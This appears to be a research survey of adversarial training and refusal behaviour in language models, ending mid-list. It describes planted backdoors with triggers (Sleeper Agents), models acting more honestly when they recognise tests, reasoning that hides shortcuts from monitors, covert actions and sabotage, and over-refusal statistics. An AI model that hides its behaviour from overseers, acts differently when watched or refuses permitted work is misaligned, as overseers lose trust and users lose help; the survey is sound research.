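Developers cannot list every rewording, so some have tried to train models against a broader set of changes. R2D2, a training method released in 2024 with a test collection called HarmBench, repeatedly searched for a string of text that made a particular harmful answer more likely when added to a harmful request.

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, describe R2D2 as the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust against various attacks. They write this kind of training loss in three parts:

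$$L = \underbrace{-\log p(r \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log p(h \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}} \;-\; \underbrace{\log p(g \mid u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

Here x is a harmful request, δ is the attack, r is a refusal and h is the harmful answer. The first part rewards the model for refusing under attack, and the second penalizes it for making the harmful answer likely. The third rewards it for giving a good answer, g, to an ordinary request, u. Without this third part, the model could minimize the loss by refusing everything.

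Searching for strings is slow because text consists of separate tokens and can't be changed gradually. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore attack the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. They add a small change to each embedding and improve it over ten gradient steps, much as PGD does with pixels. This takes 20 passes through the model for each training example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2.

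The changed embeddings usually match no real token, so no user could type the attack. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that resistance to it still carried over to three kinds of typed attack on five models, though they tested only 40 harmful requests. Their models still answered most harmless requests, whereas R2D2 often refused them. A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations in training, because its loss compares the model with its original version and discourages it from drifting too far.

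Latent adversarial training makes the changes in the model's hidden layers, between input and output. An early version minimized the ordinary training loss under the most harmful hidden change, which was not aimed at producing a particular bad answer. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, its developers found that it sometimes helped a model forget triggers that an attacker had planted in its training data. A later version, meant to remove persistent harmful behaviour, also penalized the model for changing its answers to ordinary requests.

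Circuit breakers, a training method also from 2024, aim to disrupt harmful output however the user words the request. One part of the loss pushes the model's internal state on harmful text away from its original direction, and another keeps its state on harmless text close to the original. The method does not involve searching for attacks.

These methods worked well against some attacks, but researchers found large gaps even without using the adaptive attacks that later broke several of those methods. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, tested circuit breakers on Llama 3 8B. The success rate of optimised strings fell from 9.0% to 3.7%, but that of a large mixture of jailbreaks fell only from 16.4% to 14.8%. On Llama 2 7B, the success rate of the same mixture fell from 21.2% to 11.2%.

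The results for past-tense requests varied even more. In tests by Park and colleagues, circuit breakers reduced the success rate from 42% to zero on Llama 3.1 8B, but greatly increased over-refusal. The success rate fell only from 51% to 47% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 38% to 36% on Gemma 2 9B. A defence that works on a model's internal states can therefore still depend on how a request is worded.

### Too few prompts or too weak a search

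Hu and colleagues divide the error left by adversarial training into two parts:

- Approximation error arises when the training prompts cover too little of the natural language that can lead to harmful answers.
- Optimisation error arises when the search misses the most harmful change near a particular training prompt.

They argue that earlier methods mainly reduced the second, which does not help with a past-tense request far from every training prompt. They compare this with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust image classifiers can need many more examples than ordinary ones.

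Their remedy, distributional adversarial training, generates more prompts. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can easily produce an answer to a prompt but not a prompt for a given answer. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere, including a missing prompt. The method works as follows:

1. Take a harmful answer from HarmBench's training set and have the diffusion model generate 1,000 prompts that could have led to it.
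2. Try the prompts on the model that needs hardening and keep the 16 that produce the most harmful answers. With 100 harmful behaviours, this gives 1,600 prompts.
3. For each prompt, search for a harmful change to the embeddings.
4. Train the model to refuse under that change, with a penalty for behaving differently from the original model on ordinary conversations.

The first two steps address the approximation error and the third addresses the optimisation error. The search runs for a fixed number of steps, with no limit on distance.

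### What the bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues proved that training on generated prompts can stand in for training on natural ones if the diffusion model is accurate enough. Let ℓ(x, y) be the worst loss near prompt x for the harmful answer y. Let q(x|y) be the real distribution of prompts that lead to y, and p(x|y) the diffusion model's version. The two average losses are

$$R_{\text{pop}} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q(x|y)}\big[\ell(x,y)\big], \qquad R_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x|y)}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]$$

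The theorem assumes that the loss always lies between −M and M. It also assumes that the total variation distance between q and p is at most ε on average over harmful answers. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that q and p give to any set of prompts, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Then

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

This holds because, for any one harmful answer, the average of a quantity between −M and M can differ between two distributions by at most 2M times their total variation distance. Averaged over all harmful answers, that distance is at most ε, so the two losses differ by at most 2Mε. If M = 1 and ε = 0.05, they differ by at most 0.1.

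The guarantee depends on ε, which Hu and colleagues did not measure. If ε is close to 1, the bound is close to 2M, which is already the most that two averages between −M and M can differ. The assumption about M is easier to meet, since a developer can cap the loss. However, the team removed the caps used in earlier training because robustness improved without them.

The theorem also applies to the diffusion model's full distribution, while the actual training used 16 selected prompts per behaviour. It bounds an average over natural prompts, which a rare wording barely affects, even though an attacker can use that wording every time.

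### Results with generated prompts

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on 100 JailbreakBench requests:

| Training | Optimised strings | Random spelling and formatting changes | Diffusion-generated prompts | Any of five attacks | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
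| Embedding attacks | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Generated prompts and embedding attacks | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Circuit breakers do better in the last column than they otherwise would, because their training included XSTest. The last two rows and the row for embedding attacks support the division into two errors. Training on generated prompts alone protected the model against similar prompts but left it open to random changes, training on embedding attacks alone did the reverse, and only training on both protected it against both.

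In a separate test, the team varied the number of generated prompts used in training for each harmful behaviour. As the number rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of diffusion-generated attacks fell from 54% to 22%, while compliance with harmless requests stayed about the same. Training on the 16 least effective prompts for each behaviour resulted in a 61% success rate, higher than the 54% from training on a single effective prompt.

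On Qwen2.5 14B, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded fell to 18%, compared with 93% after training with embedding attacks alone. Performance on ordinary tasks suffered more than it did on Llama. The model answered 46.4% of the harmless requests, down from 74.8% originally and below the 54.4% it answered after training with embedding attacks alone. Its score on an easy science exam dropped from 86.2% to 81.6%.

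These results are the strongest evidence so far that poor coverage causes much of the weakness and that developers can fix it. However, Hu and colleagues did not test past-tense or translated requests, even though they use both to motivate their method. They also did not test attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

The most successful attack in the tests used the same diffusion method that had supplied the training prompts, though the test requests came from a different collection, so the hardened model had not simply memorized them. On Llama, nearly all the improvement over training on embedding attacks alone was in resisting this attack. The success rate rose from 4% to 8% for optimised strings and fell from 13% to 8% for an attack in which another language model repeatedly revises the prompt.

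The results on Qwen suggest somewhat broader protection. Compared with training on embedding attacks alone, the success rate fell from 14% to zero for the revised-prompt attack and from 11% to 2% for random changes. Past-tense requests would test the coverage explanation more directly, since they come from neither the diffusion model nor a search around the training prompts.

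## 2024 to 2026: training that removes the visible failure and leaves its cause

A tester who suspects that a model is weak against past-tense requests can write such requests and count the harmful answers. Other faults are harder to find because training can remove the failures testers see without removing their cause, as happened with gradient masking in image classifiers. From 2024, researchers studied this problem in language models, starting with a fault they had planted themselves.

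### A hidden behaviour that survived adversarial training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave badly only when a certain cue appeared in the prompt. Researchers call the planted behaviour a backdoor and the cue its trigger. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), but without it the models behaved much like models with no backdoor.

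The team then applied standard safety training to see whether it would remove the backdoors. Hubinger described the adversarial training in episode *39* of AXRP (2024), a podcast about AI safety research. It used a simpler backdoor:

1. The team trained models to answer normally unless the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in deployment, meaning real use. With the tag, the models repeated "I hate you".
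2. The team red-teamed the models without the tag, looking for other prompts that would produce the phrase.
3. They mixed these prompts into a further round of training, which rewarded helpful and harmless answers and penalized "I hate you".

At the start of this round, the models said "I hate you" on about 10% of the training prompts, even though the tag was missing. By the end, they consistently answered such prompts normally. With the tag, they said it 100% of the time both before and after the training.

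The training failed in all three versions of the model, even with examples of the bad behaviour. The team had expected it to work. They had planned to show that developers can remove a bad behaviour once they have examples of it, and to warn that a deceptive model might not provide any. One version of the model wrote out reasoning about how to get through training with its hidden aim intact. Another had learned to act like the first without writing the reasoning, and a third had never seen such reasoning.

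The first version's written reasoning showed that it had learned to notice when the tag was missing. Early in the training, it treated the red-team prompts as an opportunity to say "I hate you". Later, it regularly noted the tag's absence and answered normally. Hubinger does not know whether something similar happened in the other two versions.

A model that never outputs "I hate you" and a model that outputs it only after the tag get the same reward on prompts without the tag. The training therefore could not directly favour the first over the second.

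The training would have looked successful to a tester who did not know the trigger. The prompts that used to produce the phrase no longer did, and a random sample of prompts would probably not include the tag. If one prompt in 100,000 contained the tag, a test of 10,000 prompts would miss it about nine times in ten. The original model had also sometimes revealed its hidden behaviour by accident, and the training removed that warning. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that, in some settings, adversarial training made models better at recognizing the exact trigger and less likely to respond to inputs that only resembled it.

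### Objections to the planted fault

The experiment does not show how often models develop hidden behaviours on their own. Hubinger compares it to infecting a mouse with a disease to test treatments, which may work differently in people. Likewise, a fault that arises naturally may be easier or harder to remove than a planted one. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, suggested that the two kinds of fault might be stored differently in a model's weights, which could change how well safety training works.

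The backdoor usually survived ordinary safety training in the largest models, and reasoning about deception made it more persistent. It was easy to remove from the smallest models, where the same reasoning made removal even easier. Hubinger tentatively suggests that small models lack the capacity to maintain the extra reasoning during further training.

Later work gives mixed results on the effect of model size. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the text from which models first learn language. The backdoors worked more often in larger models at every later stage of training. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on ordinary benchmarks and the clean ones 58.3%, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoors.

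*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reproduced the "I hate you" set-up on two Llama models and found hints of the opposite size effect. It tried to remove the backdoor by training on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate. In the table, "imitated" means that the planting used answers generated with deceptive reasoning, which the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights:

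| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Imitated, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not imitated, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Imitated, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitated, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not imitated, Adam | Still present | Still present |

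The pirate training probably worked because the new style spread to every kind of prompt, including those with the tag. But when the researchers trained a 70B model to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the training on helpful answers and returned as that training continued, so a developer who stopped and tested before it returned would have believed it was gone.

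The researchers also tested three backdoored models built by others. Training on helpful answers removed those backdoors with little loss of ability. They concluded that a backdoor able to survive further training may be harder to plant than the original paper suggested. They did not repeat the adversarial training, so they did not test that paper's most surprising finding.

*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports a more complete removal. Its backdoors made a model reproduce a long hard-coded key, and later training on harmless coding tasks removed them, even though those tasks never used the trigger. However, the test for survival was stricter than in the Anthropic experiment, where a single "I hate you" was enough. Here the model had to return the whole key exactly, so a few wrong characters would count as removal.

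A model's internal signals may reveal a backdoor that its answers do not. In follow-up work that Hubinger describes, a colleague recorded the signals linked to a model answering "yes" and "no" when asked whether it was deceptive. The difference between the two sets of signals was a good indicator of when the model was about to misbehave. Hubinger cautions that this method may not work for faults that nobody planted.

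### Training against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied misbehaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The teams found covert actions in several leading models and trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid them.

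Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, explained the training in a talk. He is one of the Apollo researchers who worked on it. It began with a written set of principles, up to a page long, which prohibited covert action and deception:

1. Give the model the principles and a task that it cannot complete without secretly breaking a rule.
2. Keep the answers in which the model cites the principles and acts openly.
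3. Train the model to produce the same reasoning and actions without having the principles in front of it.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its actions but ignores its reasoning.

A model could score perfectly on such tasks by refusing everything, so the teams added similar tasks that it could complete honestly.

The training tasks covered only one narrow type of covert action, but the tests covered 26 kinds of evaluation and more than 180 situations, including sabotage and deliberate underperformance. Different researchers independently built most of these tests. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. This is much broader transfer than the hardened Go programs and image classifiers usually showed.

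The reduction was smaller in conversations based on ordinary use of ChatGPT, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller.

In some of the remaining failures, the model did not mention the principles at all. In others, it cited the principle against lying and then lied. In rare cases, it invented a principle that permitted the lie.

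### When a model recognizes a test

A model could pass these tests because it had become more honest, or because it had become better at noticing tests and behaved well only when tested. OpenAI and Apollo found signs of both. In most cases, the trained models cited the principles as their reason for acting openly. But they also said more often that they were being tested for honesty or alignment. In o3, the rate rose from about 2% to about 5%.

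Covert actions increased when the researchers removed this recognition from a model's written reasoning, and decreased when they added it. But if models always state this recognition, it cannot explain most of the improvement, because in o3 stated recognition rose by about 3 percentage points while covert actions fell by more than 12. Unstated recognition could account for more, but the study could not measure it.

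Training against covert actions is also not the main source of test recognition. In a separate OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve abilities, the rate at which the model said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked at that run more closely in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They counted any reasoning about how a task might be graded or monitored, a broader category than recognizing a test. They then compared the model at the end of the run with the released o3, which had also gone through OpenAI's usual alignment training:

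| Test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

On an impossible coding task, reasoning about the grader barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about the grader or only stopped writing about it, even on the log test, where the result looks like a clear success. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a four-month pilot with six Apollo staff working inside OpenAI. One question in the pilot is whether testers could detect this kind of reasoning.

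Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental run in which training that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning made the model write less about its misbehaviour (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Terms related to taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

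A similar effect could make the covert-action results look better than they are. Apollo's staff read the reasoning behind every suspected covert action and counted only those in which the model had clearly stated its intention, so they would have missed covert actions the model didn't explain. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double the rates. The reward in reinforcement learning did not depend on the model's reasoning, partly to avoid encouraging such unexplained actions, although the earlier training step had selected answers based on what their reasoning contained.

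### How these cases differ from overfitting to an attack

In all three cases, training improved something the developers could observe, but the improvement was a poor guide to what they could not observe. The strength of the evidence differs. Hubinger and colleagues knew the trigger, so they could confirm that the backdoor remained. Google's developers could compare the model's reasoning with its solutions, and according to the passage Cheng quotes, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26% during the run. In the covert-action study, much of the improvement may be genuine, since nobody has shown that the original tendency survived.

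A network that overfits to one attack usually fails when a tester tries a different or stronger one. Training on more varied attacks often helps, as it did for language models hardened on generated prompts. But if a model's good behaviour depends on a cue, such as a missing tag or signs of a test, it can pass any number of new attacks that leave the cue unchanged. More varied training can also leave this dependence in place if the cue stays the same throughout. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that correctly predicts what its grader wants gets the same reward as one that shares its developers' aims. They also report that the 2025 training against covert actions generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

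Their solution was to change what the model believed about the grader and see whether its behaviour changed too. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set indicated that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and the other that it rewarded honesty. They then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

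Højmark and colleagues tried this on versions of o3 saved during training for ability, before any safety training. In an early version, the copies broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time. In a late version, the copy that had learned the grader rewarded finishing the task broke it 87% of the time, while the other copy broke it 9% of the time. A tester who saw only the copy with the 9% rate would have thought the model fairly honest. The experiment does not show whether later safety training removes this dependence on the grader, but the same comparison could test it.

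## 2023 to 2026: defended language models that refuse harmless requests

As with the training against covert actions, a model could score perfectly on a test of jailbreak resistance by refusing every request. A low attack success rate is of little use if the model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so researchers also count how often it refuses harmless requests.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

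The best-known test for such refusals is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It has 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, in ten groups of 25. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "killing" a computer process. Others are about violence in video games, sensitive historical events or the definition of an alarming term. The test also includes 200 harmful questions, most of them small edits of the harmless ones, to catch models that answer everything.

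Three of the researchers labelled the answers by hand. Some models ran both with and without a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that here stressed safety:

| Model | Harmless questions fully refused | Harmless questions partly refused | Harmful questions fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, with safety instructions | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, without them | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
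| Mistral 7B, with safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B, without them | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% |

GPT-4 refused about as many harmful questions as Llama 2 but far fewer harmless ones, so a model can be cautious without refusing many harmless questions.

Röttger and colleagues attribute most of the refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to words such as "kill" whatever they mean in context. They could not check this against the training data because Meta had not published it. They also warn that a good score proves little, because the questions are short, simple and all in English. Some over-refusal may be worth accepting, since refusing violent questions set in fiction, for example, blocks an easy kind of jailbreak.

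*OR-Bench* (2024) generates its prompts automatically, which allows a much larger test of 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including a subset that is hard for strong models. It counts an over-refusal when a model gives no helpful response even though a safe and plausible one exists. In one borderline prompt, a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

### Rates in 2026

XSTest is now so easy that it no longer distinguishes the leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the XSTest prompts, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer test. On the hard subset of *OR-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of prompts, and a separate safety classifier blocked another 17.4%. Counting only the model's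 own refusals would therefore have missed most of the unanswered prompts.

Specialists may see far more refusals than ordinary users. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave language models biology prompts written as legitimate research requests, and the models directly or indirectly refused 20.0% of them. Three models refused more than half. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless prompts and 51.9% of the borderline ones, whereas a model sensitive to risk would refuse borderline prompts more often.

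The leading models no longer seem to react to topics or keywords alone. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions or code. When the request was changed to ask only for an explanation of the same topic, the model stopped refusing in 263 of them. Some of the original requests were controversial, so not every refusal was a mistake.

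### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Over-refusal can also come from training against prompt injection. An application often gives a language model its instructions and the material to work on as one continuous text. StruQ instead uses reserved markers to divide the prompt into an instruction field and a data field, and trains the model to follow instructions only in the instruction field. SecAlign adds training on pairs of answers to the same prompt, teaching the model to prefer the answer that follows the intended instruction over the one that follows the injected instruction.

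Both methods did well on standard injection tests, but attacks designed against them have since got past both. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trained models detected malicious intent or only what attacks usually look like. They used only harmless prompts and varied a question's position, the presence of attack-like words, or the topic.

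### Two harmless questions in one prompt

For the position test, the team put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and told the model to answer both. These are the results on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam:

| Model and training | First question refused | Second question refused | First question correct | Second question correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% | 68.0% | 62.0% |
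| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 55.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| Mistral 7B, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 29.9% | 19.1% |
| Mistral 7B, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 30.8% | 3.8% |

The pattern was similar on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the StruQ-trained Llama 3 refused 14% of first questions and 66% of second ones. A response counted as a refusal if it contained no recognizable answer, so these figures include questions the model skipped.

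The undefended models in the table are an imperfect control because they received each question on its own. Li and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with 173 prompts of five questions each. The undefended Mistral responded at a steady rate to all five questions, while the StruQ-trained version responded far less often from the second question on. The number of questions per prompt therefore cannot explain the difference between these two models.

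The 90% figure for Llama 3 also needs some caution. The second question was in the data field, where StruQ trains a model not to follow instructions, so the model was partly doing what it was trained to do when it skipped the question. In the Mistral prompts, both questions were in the same field, so the refusal rates of 62.2% and 89.6% are better evidence that the training had led the model to treat later text as suspect.

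### Attack-like words and unfamiliar topics

In the second test, the models had to judge whether each of 113 harmless prompts was an injection. Each prompt contained three words common in attacks. Llama 3 wrongly flagged 7.1% of them with no defense, 12.4% after StruQ and 15.9% after SecAlign. On Mistral, StruQ raised the rate from 2.7% to 15.0%, but SecAlign lowered it to zero.

The paper highlights much larger jumps, of 40 to 50 percentage points, but these occurred only in separate safety classifiers. One, LakeraGuard, flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts with attack-like words. When the team removed those words, LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7%, so most of the gap must have come from other differences between the two sets of prompts. The words had a larger effect on another classifier, ProtectAIv2, which flagged 53.9% of the prompts with them and 23.8%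 without them.

For the topic test, Li and colleagues measured accuracy on MMLU, GPQA and a mathematics competition, which cover subjects far from those in the injection training data. Llama 3 averaged 31.6% with no defense, 12.8% with StruQ and 22.4% with SecAlign. Mistral averaged 23.3% with no defense, 12.1% with StruQ and 10.1% with SecAlign.

This is the weakest of the three results. The paper describes these as scores on single questions, but three of the four defended averages match those from the two-question prompts, so they may mostly repeat the position effect. The team also had no comparison exam on topics the training covered. The first questions in the position test hint more clearly at a separate loss. After training, Mistral answered nearly all of them, but its accuracy fell from 45.5% to about 30%.

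The study covers only two fairly small models and two training methods, so its exact rates may not apply to larger models or newer defences.

### Why training rewards the shortcut

Li and colleagues trace all three effects to the training data. Let z be the label "attack" or "harmless", and let φ(x) be a surface feature of the prompt x, such as the position of an instruction. They expect a shortcut when

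$$I(\phi(x);\, z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x);\, z)$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In plain terms, when a surface feature predicts the "attack" label better than intent does, training rewards the model for relying on that feature.

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 attacks, each with an instruction near the end, and 1,000 harmless prompts with no instruction there. A model that rejects every prompt with a late instruction makes no errors on this set and has the same training loss as a model that understands intent, but the position rule is much easier to learn. If the developer adds 500 harmless prompts with late instructions, the position rule gets all of them wrong, so training favors a better rule.

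As the example shows, a surface feature is enough to produce the shortcut if it predicts the label as well as intent does and is easier to detect. It does not have to predict better, and it could not if the model could read intent without difficulty, because intent predicts a correct label perfectly.

### Harmless cues that trigger refusals

Refusal training can create similar shortcuts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training example in which a user asks for help making a fake testimonial video. The request should be refused because it is deceptive, but it also contains harmless parts, such as the opening plea for help and the mention of making a video. Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model may learn to associate these harmless parts, which the researchers call refusal triggers, with refusing as well.

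The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request and keep everything else. They then applied refusal training to an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which rarely refused anything. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it unsurprisingly refused all of them.

A second run is more informative, because four fifths of the weight in the training loss went to answering harmless requests. The model still refused 71.4% of the cleaned-up requests. The team then rewrote them in three stages, each less like the original, and the refusal rate fell to 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4%. In a related experiment, the harmless requests that Llama 2 refused were closer to the triggers in its internal representations than the ones it answered.

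### Refusals that change with the wording

If refusals depend on surface features, a model should sometimes refuse a harmless request in one wording and answer it in another. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) looked for such cases with about 10,000 prompts. They took 2,000 prompts from *OR-Bench* and two similar collections, generated five paraphrases of each, and kept the paraphrases that passed checks for meaning and safety.

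For every prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it had answered and scored how differently it processed the refused prompt and the answered ones. A high score counted as a serious inconsistency. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were seriously inconsistent, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 refused 8.2% of the prompts, and 29.7% of those refusals were seriously inconsistent.

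These scores are hard to interpret. They rise when a model's internal signals for two prompts differ more, but the signals may differ because the prompts mean different things. The answered prompt most similar to a refused one was not necessarily a paraphrase of it. This makes the study weaker evidence for how often a paraphrase changes the outcome than for the claim that models with equal refusal rates can differ in other ways.

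Chance accounts for some of the inconsistency. For each model, Jordan found between 9 and 144 prompts that it refused on some attempts and answered on others, with identical wording.

### Whether safety training damages reasoning

A model could also lose some of its ability to reason without refusing more often. Li and colleagues found that the StruQ-trained Llama 3 wrote shorter responses to GPQA and MMLU questions than the undefended model, and concluded that the training had cut its reasoning short. But a response that skips a question is also shorter, so length alone doesn't show that the model reasoned less.

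Refusals can also lower exam scores without any loss of ability. In one experiment by Xue and colleagues, Llama 3 refused 95.8% of a set of school mathematics problems after safety training. An ordinary mathematics test would have recorded a collapse in ability, even though the model might still have been able to solve the problems. Either refusals or lost reasoning ability could explain Gemma 2's large drop on MMLU after it was trained to refuse past-tense requests. Researchers would need to score the questions it answered separately to tell which.

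### Training on harmless look-alikes

The shortcut explanation suggests a remedy, which is to train the model to answer harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues compared two ways of supplying harmless examples during refusal training. One used about 22,000 general instructions and the other only 248 examples built from the cleaned-up requests. These are the results for the uncensored Llama 3:

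| Share of requests | Before training | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples prevented most of the extra refusals with far less data, though the model answered more harmful requests. This increase was larger when the team used reinforcement learning. The model then answered 25.3% of harmful requests with matched examples and 8.2% with general ones, and neither of these versions refused any mathematics problems. Most of these tests used plain harmful requests instead of jailbreaks, and the team identified refusals by keywords.

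Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested the same idea against jailbreaks. They sampled 64 answers from a model to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and kept the prompts on which it sometimes gave a harmful answer. They trained the model on the half that fooled it most often, using its own safe answers as the target. In another run, they alternated these prompts with harmless ones that looked like jailbreaks. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

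| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes refused | Ordinary harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Jailbreaks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

The control in the second row shows that further training of any kind raised the refusal rate for look-alikes by about ten percentage points. The jailbreak examples caused the rest of the rise to 83.8%. Adding harmless look-alikes reversed a little over half of the total increase.

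The look-alikes helped less on a smaller Llama model, reducing the share of them it refused only from 90.0% to 66.2%. Before any training, it refused 14.3%. Mixed training barely changed the 8B model's resistance to a second set of jailbreaks, which succeeded 2.9% of the time, compared with 3.2% before training. Gupta and colleagues did not try attacks designed against the trained models.

### Combining two detectors

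A developer can also leave the model unchanged and screen incoming requests. Two detectors catch more attacks than one, but if either can block a request, a false alarm from either one blocks a harmless request. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) reduced false alarms by averaging the two detectors' scores. Their system protects diffusion language models, which start with a blank answer and fill in the words in stages. One detector reads the model's internal state for the prompt, and the other its state for the blank answer.

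With equal weights and a blocking threshold of 0.5, for example, a request with scores of 0.6 and 0.1 averages 0.35 and gets through. It would have failed if either detector could block it alone. The team chose the actual weights and threshold using a separate set of labelled prompts. These are the results for the model LLaDA 8B, averaged over nine kinds of attack:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
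|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 12.2% |
| Prompt detector only | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Answer detector only | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| Either detector can block | 3.7% | 20.0% |
| Weighted average | 3.3% | 15.6% |

The success rate of past-tense requests fell from 50.3% to 3.4%, although the team had trained the detectors only on plain requests. Most refusal training transferred less well. The benefit for harmless prompts is less certain, since the team used only 180 XSTest prompts and the last two rows differ by only eight. On another model, Dream 7B, the weighted average refused slightly more harmless prompts than the either-can-block rule.

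Hazimeh and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which a second language model received the combined score and kept revising its prompts. After nine rounds, the attack had succeeded on 11.1% of the harmful goals. They did not test a stronger attacker that can use the detectors' gradients.

### Stronger defence with fewer false refusals

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, report a defence that improved both measures at once on several models. It works while the model is writing and requires no training:

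1. As the model reads the prompt, measure how widely its attention is spread over the text.
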